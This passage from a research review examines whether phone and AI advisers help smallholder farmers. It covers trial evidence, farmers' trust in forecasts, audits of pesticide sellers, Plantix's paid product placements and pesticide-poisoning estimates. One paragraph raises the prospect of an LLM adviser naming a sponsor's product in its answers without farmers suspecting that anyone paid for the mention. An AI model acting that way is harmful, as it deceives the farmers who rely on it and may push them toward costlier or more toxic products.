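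| Outcome | 2013 draft | 2016 draft | Final version, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers buying imidacloprid, an insecticide the service recommended | 10 points more | No effect | 5 points more |
| Spending on monocrotophos, a highly hazardous insecticide | 20% lower | Clearly lower only in the group with in-person sessions | Not reported |
| Cotton yield | Not reported | 8.6% higher in the first year, only for farmers who got reminder calls | No clear effect |
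| Cumin yield | Not reported | 28% higher in the second year | 22% lower in the first year, 28% higher in the second |
| Return on each dollar spent | Not reported | More than $10 | Not estimated |

The result for monocrotophos, a dangerous pesticide, would matter most for farmers' safety, but it was already weak in the 2013 draft. The draft had spending figures for only some farmers, because many buy pesticide on credit and don't know the cost until after harvest. The quantity farmers sprayed was not significantly lower. The trial is therefore not good evidence that phone advice gets farmers to use less monocrotophos.

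In 2016, Cole and Fernando attributed the original imidacloprid finding to differences between the groups before the trial began. The final analysis adjusts for what each farmer did at the start and still shows an increase, though a smaller one. But imidacloprid is one of many products in the analysis, and an index of all the recommended pesticide choices shows no significant improvement.

Cumin is a good example of how noise can turn into a headline. Fewer than half the households grew it, and the final version estimates that the service lowered their yields by a fifth in one year and raised them by more than a quarter in the next. The average over both years is a gain of about 1%. The abstract of the 2016 draft gives only the 28%. (That draft used a different method, under which the first-year fall is much smaller.)

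The final estimate for cotton yield is a gain of 3 kg per acre on a base of 695 kg. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 3.5% to a gain of about 4.5%, so it doesn't rule out the 4% average gain that Fabregas and colleagues found for digital advice. The interval for profit runs from a fall of about 5,000 rupees to a rise of about 9,000, on profits of around 136,000. Farmers with access also spent about 1,850 rupees ($30) more on inputs, mainly seed and irrigation, without knowing whether the advice raised their profits.

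The increases in use, stated trust and reliance on phone advice remain statistically significant after every correction. The evidence for a shift towards recommended cotton inputs is much weaker. After Cole and Fernando correct for the number of outcomes they tested, chance alone would produce a result that strong about a third of the time. J-PAL's summary describes the same shift as farmers being "12.5 percent more likely" to adopt what the service recommended, but the actual figure is 0.125 standard deviations of an index, not a percentage of farmers.

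Cole co-founded PxD in 2015, so it is to the authors' credit that their final version is the most modest of the three.

### Does trust follow accuracy?

Cole and Fernando don't report how often the agronomists' answers were right, so their trial can't show whether farmers trusted the advice as much as it deserved. Weather forecasts offer a better test because farmers later see whether the forecast was right.

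The India Meteorological Department has forecast the monsoon since 1895. In *Forecasting Profitability*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) measured the forecasts' skill in each place by their correlation with the rain that fell from July to September. The forecasts are useful in some parts of India but have no skill in others.

A simple version of their model has two kinds of season, good and bad. A forecast that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, and a farmer should ignore it. The further its accuracy rises above half, the more she should spend on land preparation and planting after a good forecast. Farmers seem to behave this way. In surveyed villages where the forecast had skill, a moderately more favorable forecast (by half a standard deviation) raised planting-time spending by two-thirds. Where it had none, farmers responded "not at all", according to the 2013 paper. Rosenzweig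 and Udry dropped those words from the abstract of their 2014 revision, which says only that the response is stronger where the forecast has more skill. *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor*, a follow-up by the same researchers, finds that migration and rural wages also respond to the forecast in areas where it is accurate.

Rosenzweig and Udry found that farmers respond more to monsoon forecasts in places where the forecasts are more accurate. This is the best evidence that farmers can calibrate their trust, though it isn't obvious how they do it. Farmers can check a monsoon forecast against the rain only once a year. At conventional error rates, it would take about 29 years to detect a correlation of 0.5 between forecast and rain, and about 85 years to detect one of 0.3. Few farmers could judge a forecast's accuracy alone, but a whole village gets the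 same forecast and the same rain, and older people remember the bad years. Places with good forecasts may also differ in some other way that makes farmers respond more, but this is less likely because the result held up when Rosenzweig and Udry allowed for a variety of agricultural differences.

Daily forecasts give farmers much faster feedback, but farmers respond to it less well. In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) ran experiments with probabilistic rain forecasts. The farmers grew coffee in the Indian state of Karnataka, and the forecasts covered five days, according to PxD. The researchers found that farmers trusted the service less and used it less often after a wrong forecast, though the drop was smaller when early forecasts had been right.

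Farmers were probably wrong to lose some of this trust. If a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, about three in ten days with that forecast should stay dry, even if the probability is exactly right. PxD's *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making* reports that farmers who met false alarms did worse in later rounds of the experiment and were willing to pay less for the real service. They may have stopped using information that would have helped them.

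The trust that farmers form from early successes also depends partly on luck. Suppose one service is right 80% of the time and another 60%. About half of the better service's users will see at least one error in their first three forecasts (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49), while more than a fifth of the worse service's users will find their first three forecasts all correct (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). Some farmers will therefore trust the worse service more, even though they have all paid attention to the results.

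So farmers do respond to errors, at least when they can see them. They can easily tell that a rain forecast was wrong when the day stays dry, but they usually can't easily tell that a fertiliser dose was 20% too high.

### Advice from an AI or from a person

A farmer who can't judge the advice may judge the adviser instead. *Does trust in the extension source improve learning outcomes?* (Ngoma, Mulungu and colleagues, 2024) measured farmers' trust in different kinds of trainer in Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe. It used a standard trust game, in which a player decides how much money to hand to someone who may not return it. Farmers trusted public extension agents more than private trainers or fellow farmers, especially in Zimbabwe. Farmers place this kind of trust in a person or institution, so they would extend it to an LLM adviser only if they trusted the organisation that deployed it.

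Some people value advice less because it comes from software, even when the software performs better, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) tests for it in a survey of 250 German arable farmers. The farmers said how much they would pay for a recommendation on spraying wheat with fungicide, from an AI tool or from a human adviser. They were told each source's past success rate (85%, 90% or 95%) and that everything else was the same. At any given success rate, farmers who were more anxious about AI offered less for its advice relative to the human's, and the sample as a whole leaned towards anxiety.

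The survey's recommendations were hypothetical, and German farmers can usually hire a human adviser if they don't like the software. A smallholder who would otherwise have no adviser may be less choosy. The survey also gave farmers a success rate, which users of a real LLM adviser don't have.

By contrast, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no systematic preference for answers attributed to a human. In this online experiment outside farming, people evaluated answers to economic questions and were told that either a human or an algorithm had written them. The two results may be compatible, because Massfeller and colleagues asked people which adviser they would pay for, while Antoniou asked them to evaluate an answer. Someone might be reluctant to sign up for an AI adviser but still trust the answers it gives.

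A human check seems to reassure farmers. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a Ghanaian system in which an AI drafts a crop diagnosis and an extension officer verifies it before the farmer relies on it. In a questionnaire, farmers strongly agreed that knowing about this check increased their trust. The paper treats this as proof that purely automated advice lacks credibility. That conclusion is too strong, because the farmers were only agreeing with a statement, and the study did not randomly give some of them unchecked advice for comparison. High satisfaction scores for LLM advisers have a similar weakness.

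Even if the effect is real, it makes farmers' trust match the quality of the advice more closely only when the officer catches mistakes. An officer who approved every draft without reading it would reassure farmers just as much.

None of these studies gave smallholders the same advice and randomly told them it came from either an AI or a person. Such an experiment would be cheap, and it would be more informative if some of the advice were deliberately less reliable but still harmless, to show whether the label matters more than the quality of the advice.

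### What 60 right answers prove

Suppose a farmer has asked an LLM adviser 60 questions and every answer was right. This sounds like an excellent record. But if the adviser were wrong 5% of the time, the chance of such a run would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or a little under one in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, an error rate of nearly 5% is still compatible with her experience.

Under the statistical rule of three, the error rate after *n* right answers and no wrong ones could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) To bring that limit down to 1%, she would need 300 right answers in a row, and to reach 0.1% she would need 3,000.

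Hardly any farmer asks enough questions to judge from experience how reliable the advice is. Households with access to Avaaj Otalo asked an average of 1.7 questions in two years, according to the 2016 draft. FarmerChat's totals average about five answers per farmer. Even if all five were right, that would be compatible with an error rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

The calculation also assumes she would recognise a wrong answer. If she notices only one error in five, 60 answers with no apparent mistake are compatible with an error rate of about 25% (5% / 0.2).

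A bigger problem is that a farmer's experience with an adviser covers only the kinds of question she has asked. In a hypothetical example, an adviser wrongly answers 1% of everyday questions, such as when to plant, and 20% of questions about pesticide doses. After 60 everyday questions each, about 55% of its users will have had no wrong answers (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). When one of them first asks about a dose, she has never seen the adviser make a mistake, yet the chance of a wrong answer is one in five. More right answers about planting dates would increase her confidence but wouldn't make the dose advice any safer.

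An overall accuracy figure can mislead the deployer in the same way. If one question in thirty is about doses, this adviser is right more than 98% of the time.

Some errors also do much more harm than others. Planting a few days late usually does little harm, while spraying ten times the right dose of pesticide can destroy a crop or poison the person spraying. Questions about pests are common, as Avaaj Otalo's users showed, but some of the most dangerous questions are rare. A farmer may ask only once in her life whether she can mix two particular products, or what to do for a son who is vomiting after spraying. She has no past answers to those questions to judge by, so she has to rely on trust she built up on easier ones.

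It is uncertain how much farmers' trust in advice on one topic carries over to another. Cole and Fernando asked for a single trust score for all phone-based information, so their data can't separate topics. The closest evidence is that early successes in weather forecasts soften the effect of later errors on trust. But there is reason to expect trust to carry over more with an LLM adviser than with a person. An agronomist asked about something she doesn't know well may hesitate or suggest asking somebody else, whereas an LLM may give a pesticide dose as fluently as a planting date unless someone has designed it to do otherwise.

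To know whether to trust the adviser on doses, a farmer would need to see how well it answered several hundred dose questions, with agronomists marking the answers. She can't run that test herself, but the deployer can run it before any farmer calls.

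## What advice do farmers get from the shop that sells them pesticide?

Farmers mostly get poor advice from pesticide shops, and often get none at all. Researchers have audited sellers in the Andes, Uganda and the Indian state of Gujarat. In each place, a large share of what the sellers recommended or sold was wrong for the pest, at the wrong dose or not approved for that use.

An AI adviser would often, though not always, compete with these sellers. Cole and Sharma (2017), in *The Promise and Challenges of Implementing ICT in Indian Agriculture*, report that in a 2013 national survey of Indian farm households, 8% had received technical advice from private commercial agents and 6% from extension agents, while 59% had received none. Sellers matter more for pesticide advice because farmers have to go to them anyway. Many of the cotton growers in the Avaaj Otalo trial relied mainly on dealers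 for this advice.

### The Andean audit

The largest audit is *Pesticide misuse among small Andean farmers stems from pervasive misinformation by retailers* (Struelens, Rivera and colleagues, 2022). Local farmers and agronomy students posed as customers at 1,489 shops and market stalls in Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. Each showed the seller a photograph of a common pest, said it was attacking their crop, and asked what the pest was, what to spray, how much and how often. They left without buying anything and immediately told a researcher what advice they remembered. The team then compared that advice with the manufacturers' datasheets.

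Only 11.8% of the recommendations were right at every step.

| Step | What counted as an error | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the pest | The wrong species, or a vague word such as "insect" | 23.3% |
| Type of product | A fungicide for an insect, or an insecticide for a fungus | 13.9% |
| Product for that pest | A product whose datasheet didn't list both the crop and the pest | 48.7% |
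| Dose | A dose outside the range on the datasheet | 52.4% |

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the shares don't add up to the total. (Multiplying the four success rates gives about 16%. The gap may come from answers with missing information, which the researchers left out of these percentages.)

About a third of the doses were too high, by up to eight times the upper limit, and nearly a fifth were too low, by up to five times. Too high a dose wastes money and exposes the farmer to more poison than necessary, while too low a dose can leave the pest alive, and the farmer may then spray again with more.

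The 11.8% is a strict measure. Many datasheets don't mention minor crops such as Andean lupine, so a seller could give sensible advice about one of these and still fail the third step. Potatoes accounted for 93.4% of the correct recommendations. If a seller suggested several products, all of them had to be right. So the share of advice that would have worked is probably higher than 11.8%. But selling a fungicide to kill insects is a mistake whether or not the datasheet mentions the crop. The team also couldn't assess the 23.7% of products that were missing from official databases, some of which may have come from the black market.

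Much of the advice was also more dangerous than necessary. Of the products recommended, 44.8% contained ingredients that the European Union doesn't approve, and only 2% of sellers could offer an organic alternative when asked.

### What Ugandan dealers say and do

In late 2019, researchers in central and western Uganda interviewed 402 pesticide dealers and sent 94 local farmers to buy from some of them. The farmers had learned a four-sentence description of fall armyworm, a caterpillar that severely damages maize. Although 97.0% of dealers said advising customers was their responsibility, only 26.6% of the farmers received any advice beyond which product to buy (the same paper elsewhere gives 27 farmers, or 29%). Fewer than one in ten were told anything about protective clothing.

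Many dealers knew more than they volunteered. When farmers asked whether the product was dangerous to their health, 79% of dealers said it was, and most dealers who were asked about protection suggested protective equipment. Others were less helpful, including one who said there was no side effect "unless you drink it" and another who recommended cold milk after spraying.

Of the products the farmers bought, 53.2% were officially recommended for fall armyworm. The rest may have worked, but the agriculture ministry hadn't approved them for that pest.

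Uganda requires pesticide dealers to be trained and certified in safe handling, but only 55.7% of the dealers studied had the certificate. Certified dealers knew more when interviewed, but they were not clearly more likely to give advice or to sell a less toxic product. The 94 purchases may be too few to show a difference. In *The role of agro-input dealer certification in promoting sustainable pest control*, Tambo, Holmes and colleagues (2024) surveyed 557 dealers across Uganda and found that certified dealers were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to stock biopesticides, which are made from living organisms or plant extracts. That may be partly because conscientious dealers are keener to get certified. Only 16% of all the shops sold any biopesticide, while 98% sold at least one high-risk pesticide.

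### The audit in Gujarat

Cole and Sharma describe a much smaller audit from 2012, covering 36 dealers in two townships. An observer sat in each shop for about four hours, with the dealer's permission, and wrote down what customers asked and what the dealer told them. An agronomist then rated the advice, but the notes were too thin to judge 40% of it. The agronomist strongly disagreed with 28% and strongly agreed with 17%.

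These figures rest on one agronomist's opinion, and another might have rated the advice more favorably. But the dealers knew somebody was watching, so their everyday advice may be worse.

Much of the bad advice was to buy monocrotophos, the highly hazardous insecticide that featured in early drafts of the Avaaj Otalo paper. It doesn't work against many local pests, but it reportedly gives leaves a green sheen that farmers mistake for a sign of fertility, so they may well be satisfied with the dealer's recommendation.

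### What the seller earns

A dealer earns money when the farmer buys something, and nothing for advising her to wait a week or pick the caterpillars off by hand. Dealers also earn more on some products than on others. To take invented figures, a dealer who makes 50 cents on the right product and $1.50 on the wrong one triples the profit by recommending the wrong one. The need for repeat business should discourage this only if the farmer can tell that the product failed, and with monocrotophos she may think it worked.

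The audits don't show how much of the bad advice comes from this incentive, because none of them compared the advice with what dealers earned on each product. Some of the errors look more like ignorance. A dealer trying to sell as much as possible wouldn't recommend a fifth of the proper dose, and confusing insects with fungi doesn't seem to benefit anyone. Ugandan dealers worked about twelve hours a day, seven days a week, for around $54 a month, and nearly half of those interviewed were employees rather than owners.

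An AI adviser could help with ignorance. Whether it would also remove the incentive depends on who pays for it.

### Apps that earn from input companies

The best-documented case is Plantix, a free app that diagnoses crop problems from photographs. Plantix reports 20 million diagnoses a year. Its founders wanted to reduce pesticide use. CGIAR's *Artificial intelligence to track pests and diseases in India* quotes an early supporter who saw digital advice as a way to help farmers who "often are tricked by traders".

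FERN's *This app set out to fight pesticides* (2024), an investigation by a non-profit newsroom, describes how the app's business changed. At first, the app suggested active ingredients and left farmers to ask a shop or extension agent about products and doses. Around 2018, when the company needed money, it began planning a marketplace that would name a brand and direct the farmer to a local seller. Alfonso Mateo Penas, the only plant pathologist on staff, wanted the app to ask first for more photographs and details such as the planting schedule, because different diseases can look alike. The founders decided this would take too long and might put off impatient farmers, and Penas left in 2019.

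Plantix later began buying pesticides in bulk from manufacturers and selling them to shops. Helm, a German chemicals distributor, invested in the company in 2020 and became its majority owner in 2023. *The exploratory assetization of a crop protection app*, an academic study of eight years of the app's history, found that the app changed "gradually and quite radically" as the company turned it into an asset.

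Input companies can now pay for their product to appear as the "Plantix Pick" when a farmer receives a diagnosis. They can target farmers by region, crop and disease, and choose the product's name, picture and link to a nearby shop, according to Plantix's page for advertisers, *Reach a farmer in Maharashtra*. The page reports that one pesticide campaign in 2025 got 83,000 clicks from 730,000 impressions. Another Plantix page, *Right Moment. Right Farmers. Real Results*, calls what appear to be the same 83,000 clicks "product recommendations". Plantix also sells outbreak alerts to input companies' sales staff, according to its *Crop Insights* page, so a farmer who ignores the advertisement may still get a visit from a salesperson.

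Plantix and its owner, HELM, have responded to the charge that this encourages pesticide use. HELM (2023) said the acquisition would help reduce "the misuse of crop protection products". Simone Strey, a co-founder of Plantix, told FERN that the company favours integrated pest management, which uses chemicals only when needed, but that she would gladly recommend a "heavy chemical" if it saved a smallholder's crop. In CIO Insider's *Plantix*, the company says it brought in retailers because a diagnosis was no use to farmers whose local shop didn't stock the right product. *Plantix Crop Doctor*, a listing by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, says the app takes no commission on pesticide sales.

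These are reasonable answers. Plantix charges a fee for advertising rather than a commission, so it doesn't lose a sale each time a farmer decides not to spray. But advertisers will stop paying if farmers don't buy, and a diagnosis that calls for no treatment gives them nothing to advertise. Even when the diagnosis is correct, a paid placement can also promote a product that is more toxic or expensive than necessary.

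Strey's evidence that the app helps farmers is a company survey of 416 users, sponsored by one of its investors, in which 20% reported higher crop production. That is weak evidence about pesticide use. But FERN doesn't show that Plantix users spray more than other farmers. Plantix could find out fairly cheaply by hiding the paid product from a random share of users and later asking all users what they had sprayed.

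Other companies use the same diagnostic software in their own apps. Syngenta, which makes pesticides and seeds, uses it in Cropwise Grower. A Syngenta executive quoted in AgroSpectrum Asia expects digital tools to help farmers make better decisions and lose less of their crop. In Plantix's *Launch APIs that engage farmers and drive conversions*, another Syngenta manager calls the software a bridge between the company's "innovative product portfolio" and farmers' needs. On the same page, Plantix invites clients to link their product catalogues to the diagnosis and promises three to five times as many sales conversions. FarmerChat also uses the software, but linking a catalogue is optional, and nothing on the page suggests that FarmerChat shows sponsored products.

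The same incentive could be harder to spot in a chatbot. Farmers know that a shopkeeper is selling something, and they may recognise a banner as an advertisement. If an LLM adviser names a sponsor's product in its answer, a farmer has little reason to suspect that anyone paid for the mention.

### Does an AI adviser only have to beat the shop?

A deployer could make a good case that an imperfect AI adviser is still worth offering because the shop's advice is so bad. Plantix's company claims around 95% accuracy for the app, according to FERN, while Andean sellers identified the pest correctly about 77% of the time. The comparison is rough because the photographs and crops were different, and identification was one of the steps the sellers did better.

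Struelens and colleagues also tested how much better the product choices could be, using an "expert model", which is a simple rule rather than an AI system. For each crop and pest, it took the suitable products that sellers in that country had named and selected one at random from the least toxic category available. None of the products it selected were in the World Health Organization's most toxic category, and the share of practically non-toxic products increased by 12.4%.

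So safer products were already on sale. But the researchers told the model what the pest was, and a real adviser would have to work that out. The model could also choose any suitable product that sellers had named anywhere in the country, including products a farmer's nearest shop may not stock. For a fair test, researchers would have to put the same photographs and questions to the shops and the AI adviser, and have agronomists mark the answers without knowing who or what gave them.

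Even an excellent AI adviser wouldn't entirely replace the shop, because the farmer still has to buy the product there, and if it's out of stock, the dealer will probably suggest another. In Uganda, a quarter of shops sold pesticide they had repackaged, and a tenth sold it in unmarked or unlabelled containers. The right dose depends on the concentration, so an adviser's dose can be correct for the product but wrong for what is in the farmer's bottle.

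A more serious objection is that an AI adviser may give many farmers the same wrong answer at once. Suppose 1,000 farmers have the same pest, each asks a different shop, and each shop has a 50% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. About 500 farmers will get bad advice, and the number will nearly always be between 470 and 530. Now suppose they all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer and is wrong for 10% of pests. All 1,000 will get bad advice if their pest is one of that 10%, and none will otherwise.

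The model still does much better on average, with 100 farmers misled per pest instead of 500. What correlation changes is the spread around the average:

standard deviation of the share misled = √[*p*(1 − *p*) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)]

Here *p* is the error rate, *N* is the number of farmers, and *ρ* is the correlation between one farmer's chance of bad advice and another's. *ρ* is 0 for the independent shops and 1 for the single model. The standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points for the shops and 30 for the model.

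Real shops aren't independent, though, because they buy from the same suppliers and pick up the same habits, as the monocrotophos in Gujarat suggests. In the Andes, three modes of action (ways of killing the pest) featured in 88% of insecticide recommendations. Even a correlation of 0.1 between shops would raise their standard deviation from 1.6 points to about 16. An LLM's answers vary somewhat with the wording of the question, so the correlation between them is probably below 1.

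Shared mistakes can do more harm per farmer than separate ones. If one family loses its crop, the neighbours can lend it food, but not if they have all lost theirs. Farmers also can't learn much by comparing fields if everyone sprayed the same thing. In this example, a shared mistake would have to do five times as much harm per farmer as a separate one to cancel out the model's advantage (500 / 100). That seems unlikely for a product that merely doesn't work. It is more plausible for advice that poisons people, if the local clinic can treat one patient but not fifty.

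A shared mistake is also easier to fix if somebody notices it, because the deployer can correct one model for everyone, while retraining 1,489 sellers would take years.

The other objection is that a farmer can find a shopkeeper and complain. Cole and Sharma note that dealers often farm in the same area as their customers, so a dealer who ruins a customer's crop may have to face that customer every week. Formal accountability looks much weaker. Only 5.7% of the Ugandan shops could show an up-to-date licence, and inspectors mostly looked for counterfeits and missing licences, not bad advice. None of the audits recorded whether farmers got their money back. Farmers can also only complain about mistakes they notice, and they seldom notice a wrong dose.

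Doing better than the shop is a good reason to offer an AI adviser, but it doesn't show that the adviser is safe enough. An adviser that was right 30% of the time might beat the Andean sellers and still recommend the wrong product or dose to most farmers. If a simple check, such as the extra photographs that Penas wanted, could prevent many of those errors, the deployer should include it even if the adviser already does better than the shop.

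## Does phone advice reduce pesticide misuse or add to it?

Phone advice seems to make some farmers more careful with pesticide, but the evidence comes almost entirely from what they tell interviewers. In the most thorough trial, farmers who got training and text messages said they wore gloves more often and had fewer symptoms of poisoning. None of the trials below shows that farmers used less pesticide, and none was designed to find out whether the advice hurt anyone.

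### Four kinds of misuse

A farmer can misuse pesticide by choosing a wrong or banned product, using the wrong dose, spraying at the wrong time, or spraying without protective gear. Phone messages can help with some of these problems more than others.

A message can name the right product, but the farmer still depends on the shop to supply it.

Farmers often use the wrong dose of pesticide. *Strategies for breaking insecticide resistance in Spodoptera frugiperda infesting maize*, a recent review, cites a survey of 100 maize farmers in which only 24% used the recommended dose of insecticide. A text message can state a dose, but someone writing one message for thousands of farmers has to guess the concentration of their products and the size of their sprayers.

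Phone advice is best suited to telling farmers when to spray, because the best week depends on the place and the season, the message fits in one line, and a farmer who gets the timing right saves more of her own crop. It is less suited to the pre-harvest interval, the number of days a farmer must leave between the last spraying and the harvest so that residues can break down. Waiting mainly protects whoever eats the crop, and it may cost the farmer a sale. *Reducing pesticide risks through social and behavior change communication* (Njenga, Kansiime and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86.4% of farmers surveyed after a Kenyan campaign of radio and group training said they kept to the interval. However, the campaign was not a randomised trial, and few farmers would tell an interviewer that they sell tomatoes too soon after spraying.

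A reminder may well be enough to get a farmer to buy gloves, which are cheap, but it is less likely to get her to wear a full protective suit in hot weather. The international code of conduct on pesticides says that smallholders in hot climates should avoid products that require uncomfortable or expensive protection. Choosing a less toxic alternative to these products is better than any message about equipment.

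### How many farmers does pesticide poison?

The latest global estimate is 402 to 433 million cases of unintentional acute pesticide poisoning and about 11,000 deaths a year. The number of cases would mean about 46% of the world's 934 million farmers and farm workers are affected. *Worldwide unintentional acute pesticide poisonings* (Boedeker, Watts and colleagues, 2026) bases the estimate on a review of 214 articles and on death records from the World Health Organization.

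The estimate of non-fatal pesticide poisonings relies mostly on surveys that asked farmers whether they had felt ill after spraying. It multiplies the share who said yes in each country by the number of people working in agriculture, then scales up the totals to cover countries without data. In India, for example, 11 publications gave an average of 73%. For 230 million agricultural workers, that comes to 169 million cases, or nearly two-fifths of the world total.

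This is closer to a count of farmers with symptoms than of confirmed poisonings. These symptoms include headache and nausea, which a day's work in the sun can also cause. Boedeker and colleagues cite an experiment by Kofod and colleagues in which farmers sprayed either chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, or neem, a plant extract used as a placebo. Symptoms were common in both groups, and a blood test showed no difference between them.

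The estimate also depends heavily on how poisoning is defined. On average, 50% of farmers counted as poisoned in surveys that required only one symptom, compared with 20% in surveys that required two or more. Applying 20% to all 934 million would give about 187 million cases, but this is only a rough alternative because it rests on seven sets of results. The surveys are also hard to compare. The average was lower in surveys that asked about a farmer's whole life (34%) than in those that asked about one year (41%), which would be impossible if they had questioned the same people in the same way.

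The range of 402 to 433 million doesn't reflect most of this uncertainty. The researchers got it by recalculating without the weaker studies, but the remaining studies still relied largely on farmers' own reports.

Many publications quote an older figure of 385 million from the same team. The journal withdrew that paper because, according to its *Retraction Note* (2024), the team had treated some answers about whether farmers had *ever* been poisoned as if they covered a single year. The authors disagreed, and their new calculation suggests this problem made little difference. Both sides have an interest in the result. The authors work for Pesticide Action Network, which campaigns against hazardous pesticides, and one of the complaints about the paper came from CropLife, which lobbies for the pesticide industry. The true number of poisonings could be far below 400 million and still be very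 large.

### Training and texts in Uganda

The trial that comes closest to measuring health took place in two districts of Uganda. Ssekkadde, Tomberge and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Intervention Effects on Pesticide-Related Knowledge, Attitudes, Practices, Exposure, and Health*, studied 539 farmers who grew heavily sprayed crops such as tomatoes and watermelons. They randomly divided 12 subcounties into three groups. The first group attended a two-day training on pesticide safety. The second attended the training and then got 20 texts over eight months urging them to buy and use protective equipment. The control group got neither. The researchers interviewed everyone at the start and again a year later.

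The table shows the difference between each group and the control group. The figures for gloves come from a companion paper, Ssekkadde, Jonitz and colleagues (2026), *Behavior change through educational interventions and text messaging*.

| Outcome | Training only | Training and texts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score | 4.4 points higher | 6.1 points higher |
| General practice score | No clear change | No clear change |
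| Glove use | 17% higher | 30% higher |
| Exposure score | 1.2 lower | 1.6 lower |
| Symptoms of poisoning | No clear change | 1.1 lower |

The practice score covered 15 habits, such as following the label and disposing of containers safely, but not protective equipment. The training taught these habits but didn't clearly change them, while glove use, the subject of the texts, did improve. The researchers suspect that two days of training covered more than farmers could take in. The texts' contribution is less certain, because the uncertainty ranges for the two glove results overlap and no group got texts without training.

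The researchers calculated exposure from farmers' answers, so the fall in exposure is not separate evidence that farmers came into contact with less pesticide. A farmer who mixes pesticide and sprays it from a knapsack starts with a high score, which falls if she says she wears protection, changes her clothes and showers afterwards. The score ignores which product she sprays, so a farmer who bought gloves and switched to a much more toxic insecticide would appear safer.

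The size of the effect on symptoms is unclear. The paper gives the reduction as 1.1% of a list of 31 symptoms, or about a third of one symptom per farmer. But the reported drops in exposure, 1.2% and 1.6%, don't fit the rest of the results. The part of the score that covers protective equipment improved by 12 to 16 points out of 100, which should have reduced exposure by roughly 10 points. The exposure figures make sense if they are points on the original 13-point scale rather than percentages. If the symptoms figure is mislabelled in the same way, farmers who got texts had about one fewer symptom, which would be a substantial improvement on a starting average of five.

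All of this evidence is self-reported and, as in the lime trials, the texts may have changed what farmers said more than what they did. For symptoms, the bias could instead make the advice look less effective than it is, since a farmer who has just learned that dizziness is a sign of poisoning may be more likely to report it. Observers visiting on spraying days could at least check whether farmers wear gloves.

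### Texts about fall armyworm

Researchers have run larger trials of texts about fall armyworm, a maize pest. In Zambia, PxD worked with CABI, an international non-profit that specialises in crop pests. They randomly assigned 105 farming areas to get texts and 68 to a control group, then sent 39 messages to 86,244 farmers during the 2019–2020 season. The messages covered how to check the crop, control the pest and use pesticide correctly.

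PxD's *The Impact of Digital Extension Messages* reports results from phone interviews with 3,028 farmers. On a five-question quiz, farmers in the texted areas got 68.3% of the questions right, against 66.5% in the control group, or about one more right answer for every eleven farmers. On an index of self-reported practices, the texted group scored 82.3% and the control group 78.6%. The effect on practices is modest but believable. Because the index combines several practices, it doesn't show whether anybody used a safer product or a better dose.

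PxD and CABI also worked together in Kenya, where CABI's Pest Risk Information Service (PRISE) predicts when spraying will be most effective. PxD's *PRISE* entry for 2019 describes a randomised trial with 8,600 maize farmers. It tested the effect of sending one group an extra series of messages about recognising and managing the pest. Both groups got messages about when to spray, so the trial couldn't show whether that advice worked. With the extra messages, the share of farmers who said they had used a natural method, such as applying ash or pepper, rose by 5.5 percentage points from 24.9%. The share who reported an "inappropriate" practice fell from 3.9% to 1.4%. Severe infestations were about equally common in both groups.

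The next year's trial was much bigger, with 49,498 growers of maize, beans or tomatoes, and it did compare farmers who got spray-timing messages with farmers who didn't. But PxD's *PRISE* entry for 2020 mainly reports how farmers used the text service. The messages raised the share who looked at the menu for their crop by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the share who unsubscribed by up to 2 points. Over 85% of farmers surveyed said the predictions were accurate, but many didn't apply the recommended pesticides, mainly because of the cost.

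In Myanmar, advice on pesticide safety improved knowledge more than behaviour. *Effectiveness of a remote agricultural extension program in times of crisis* (Goeb, Maredia and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 1,114 maize-growing households in 2021, soon after a military coup. One group got four texts directly. In another, the researchers texted selected "lead farmers" and paid them to pass on the advice. The farmers who got direct texts learned more about which pesticides are toxic, but their practices didn't noticeably improve. Only 30% took up the messages, perhaps because people were wary of unsolicited texts so soon after the coup. The lead-farmer group was about 6 percentage points more likely to check the crop for pests, although that result is only weakly significant.

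### Campaigns and pest alerts

Studies without random assignment report much bigger benefits. CABI ran campaigns in Rwanda and Uganda that combined texts and radio with village rallies or video screenings. According to PlantwisePlus Blog's *Multiple channels work best when sharing information about safer pesticide use* (2023), Rwandan farmers who received safety advice were 48% less likely to have symptoms of pesticide poisoning than those who didn't. The campaigns were also associated with more use of protective equipment and safer alternatives, but they didn't discourage farmers from using synthetic pesticides.

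The campaign may not have caused the fall of nearly half in reported illness. Farmers who go to plant health rallies are probably more careful than neighbours who stay at home, and they might have had fewer symptoms anyway. Statistical adjustments can allow for differences that the researchers recorded, such as education, but carefulness is hard to record. CABI also led the study of its own campaign. The result is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how many illnesses the campaign prevented.

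Khonje, Tambo and colleagues (2025), in *Provision of pest alerts is associated with better farm performance in Africa*, surveyed more than 4,000 farmers in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi and Zambia. Farmers who got PRISE alerts were 8 to 32 percentage points more likely to use integrated pest management, and their yields and incomes were 18–26% higher. The researchers, who all work for CABI, rightly call these associations. Greater use of integrated pest management also does not necessarily mean safer pesticide use here. The approach is supposed to keep chemicals as a last resort, but the study counted chemical control as one of its five practices, so a farmer who started spraying because of an alert could count as having adopted it.

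### Smartphones and pesticide spending in China

Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Smartphone access, digital economy, and pesticide use intensity*, found by contrast that Chinese farm households with a smartphone spent about 8% more on pesticide per hectare overall. The difference, based on surveys from 2015, 2017 and 2019, was significant only at the lenient 10% level. It varied with the strength of the province's digital economy, which the researchers measured with an index of things like internet access and online finance. Their coefficients imply that smartphone households spent roughly 29% more than households without one where the index was one standard deviation below average, and 24% less where it was one standard deviation above.

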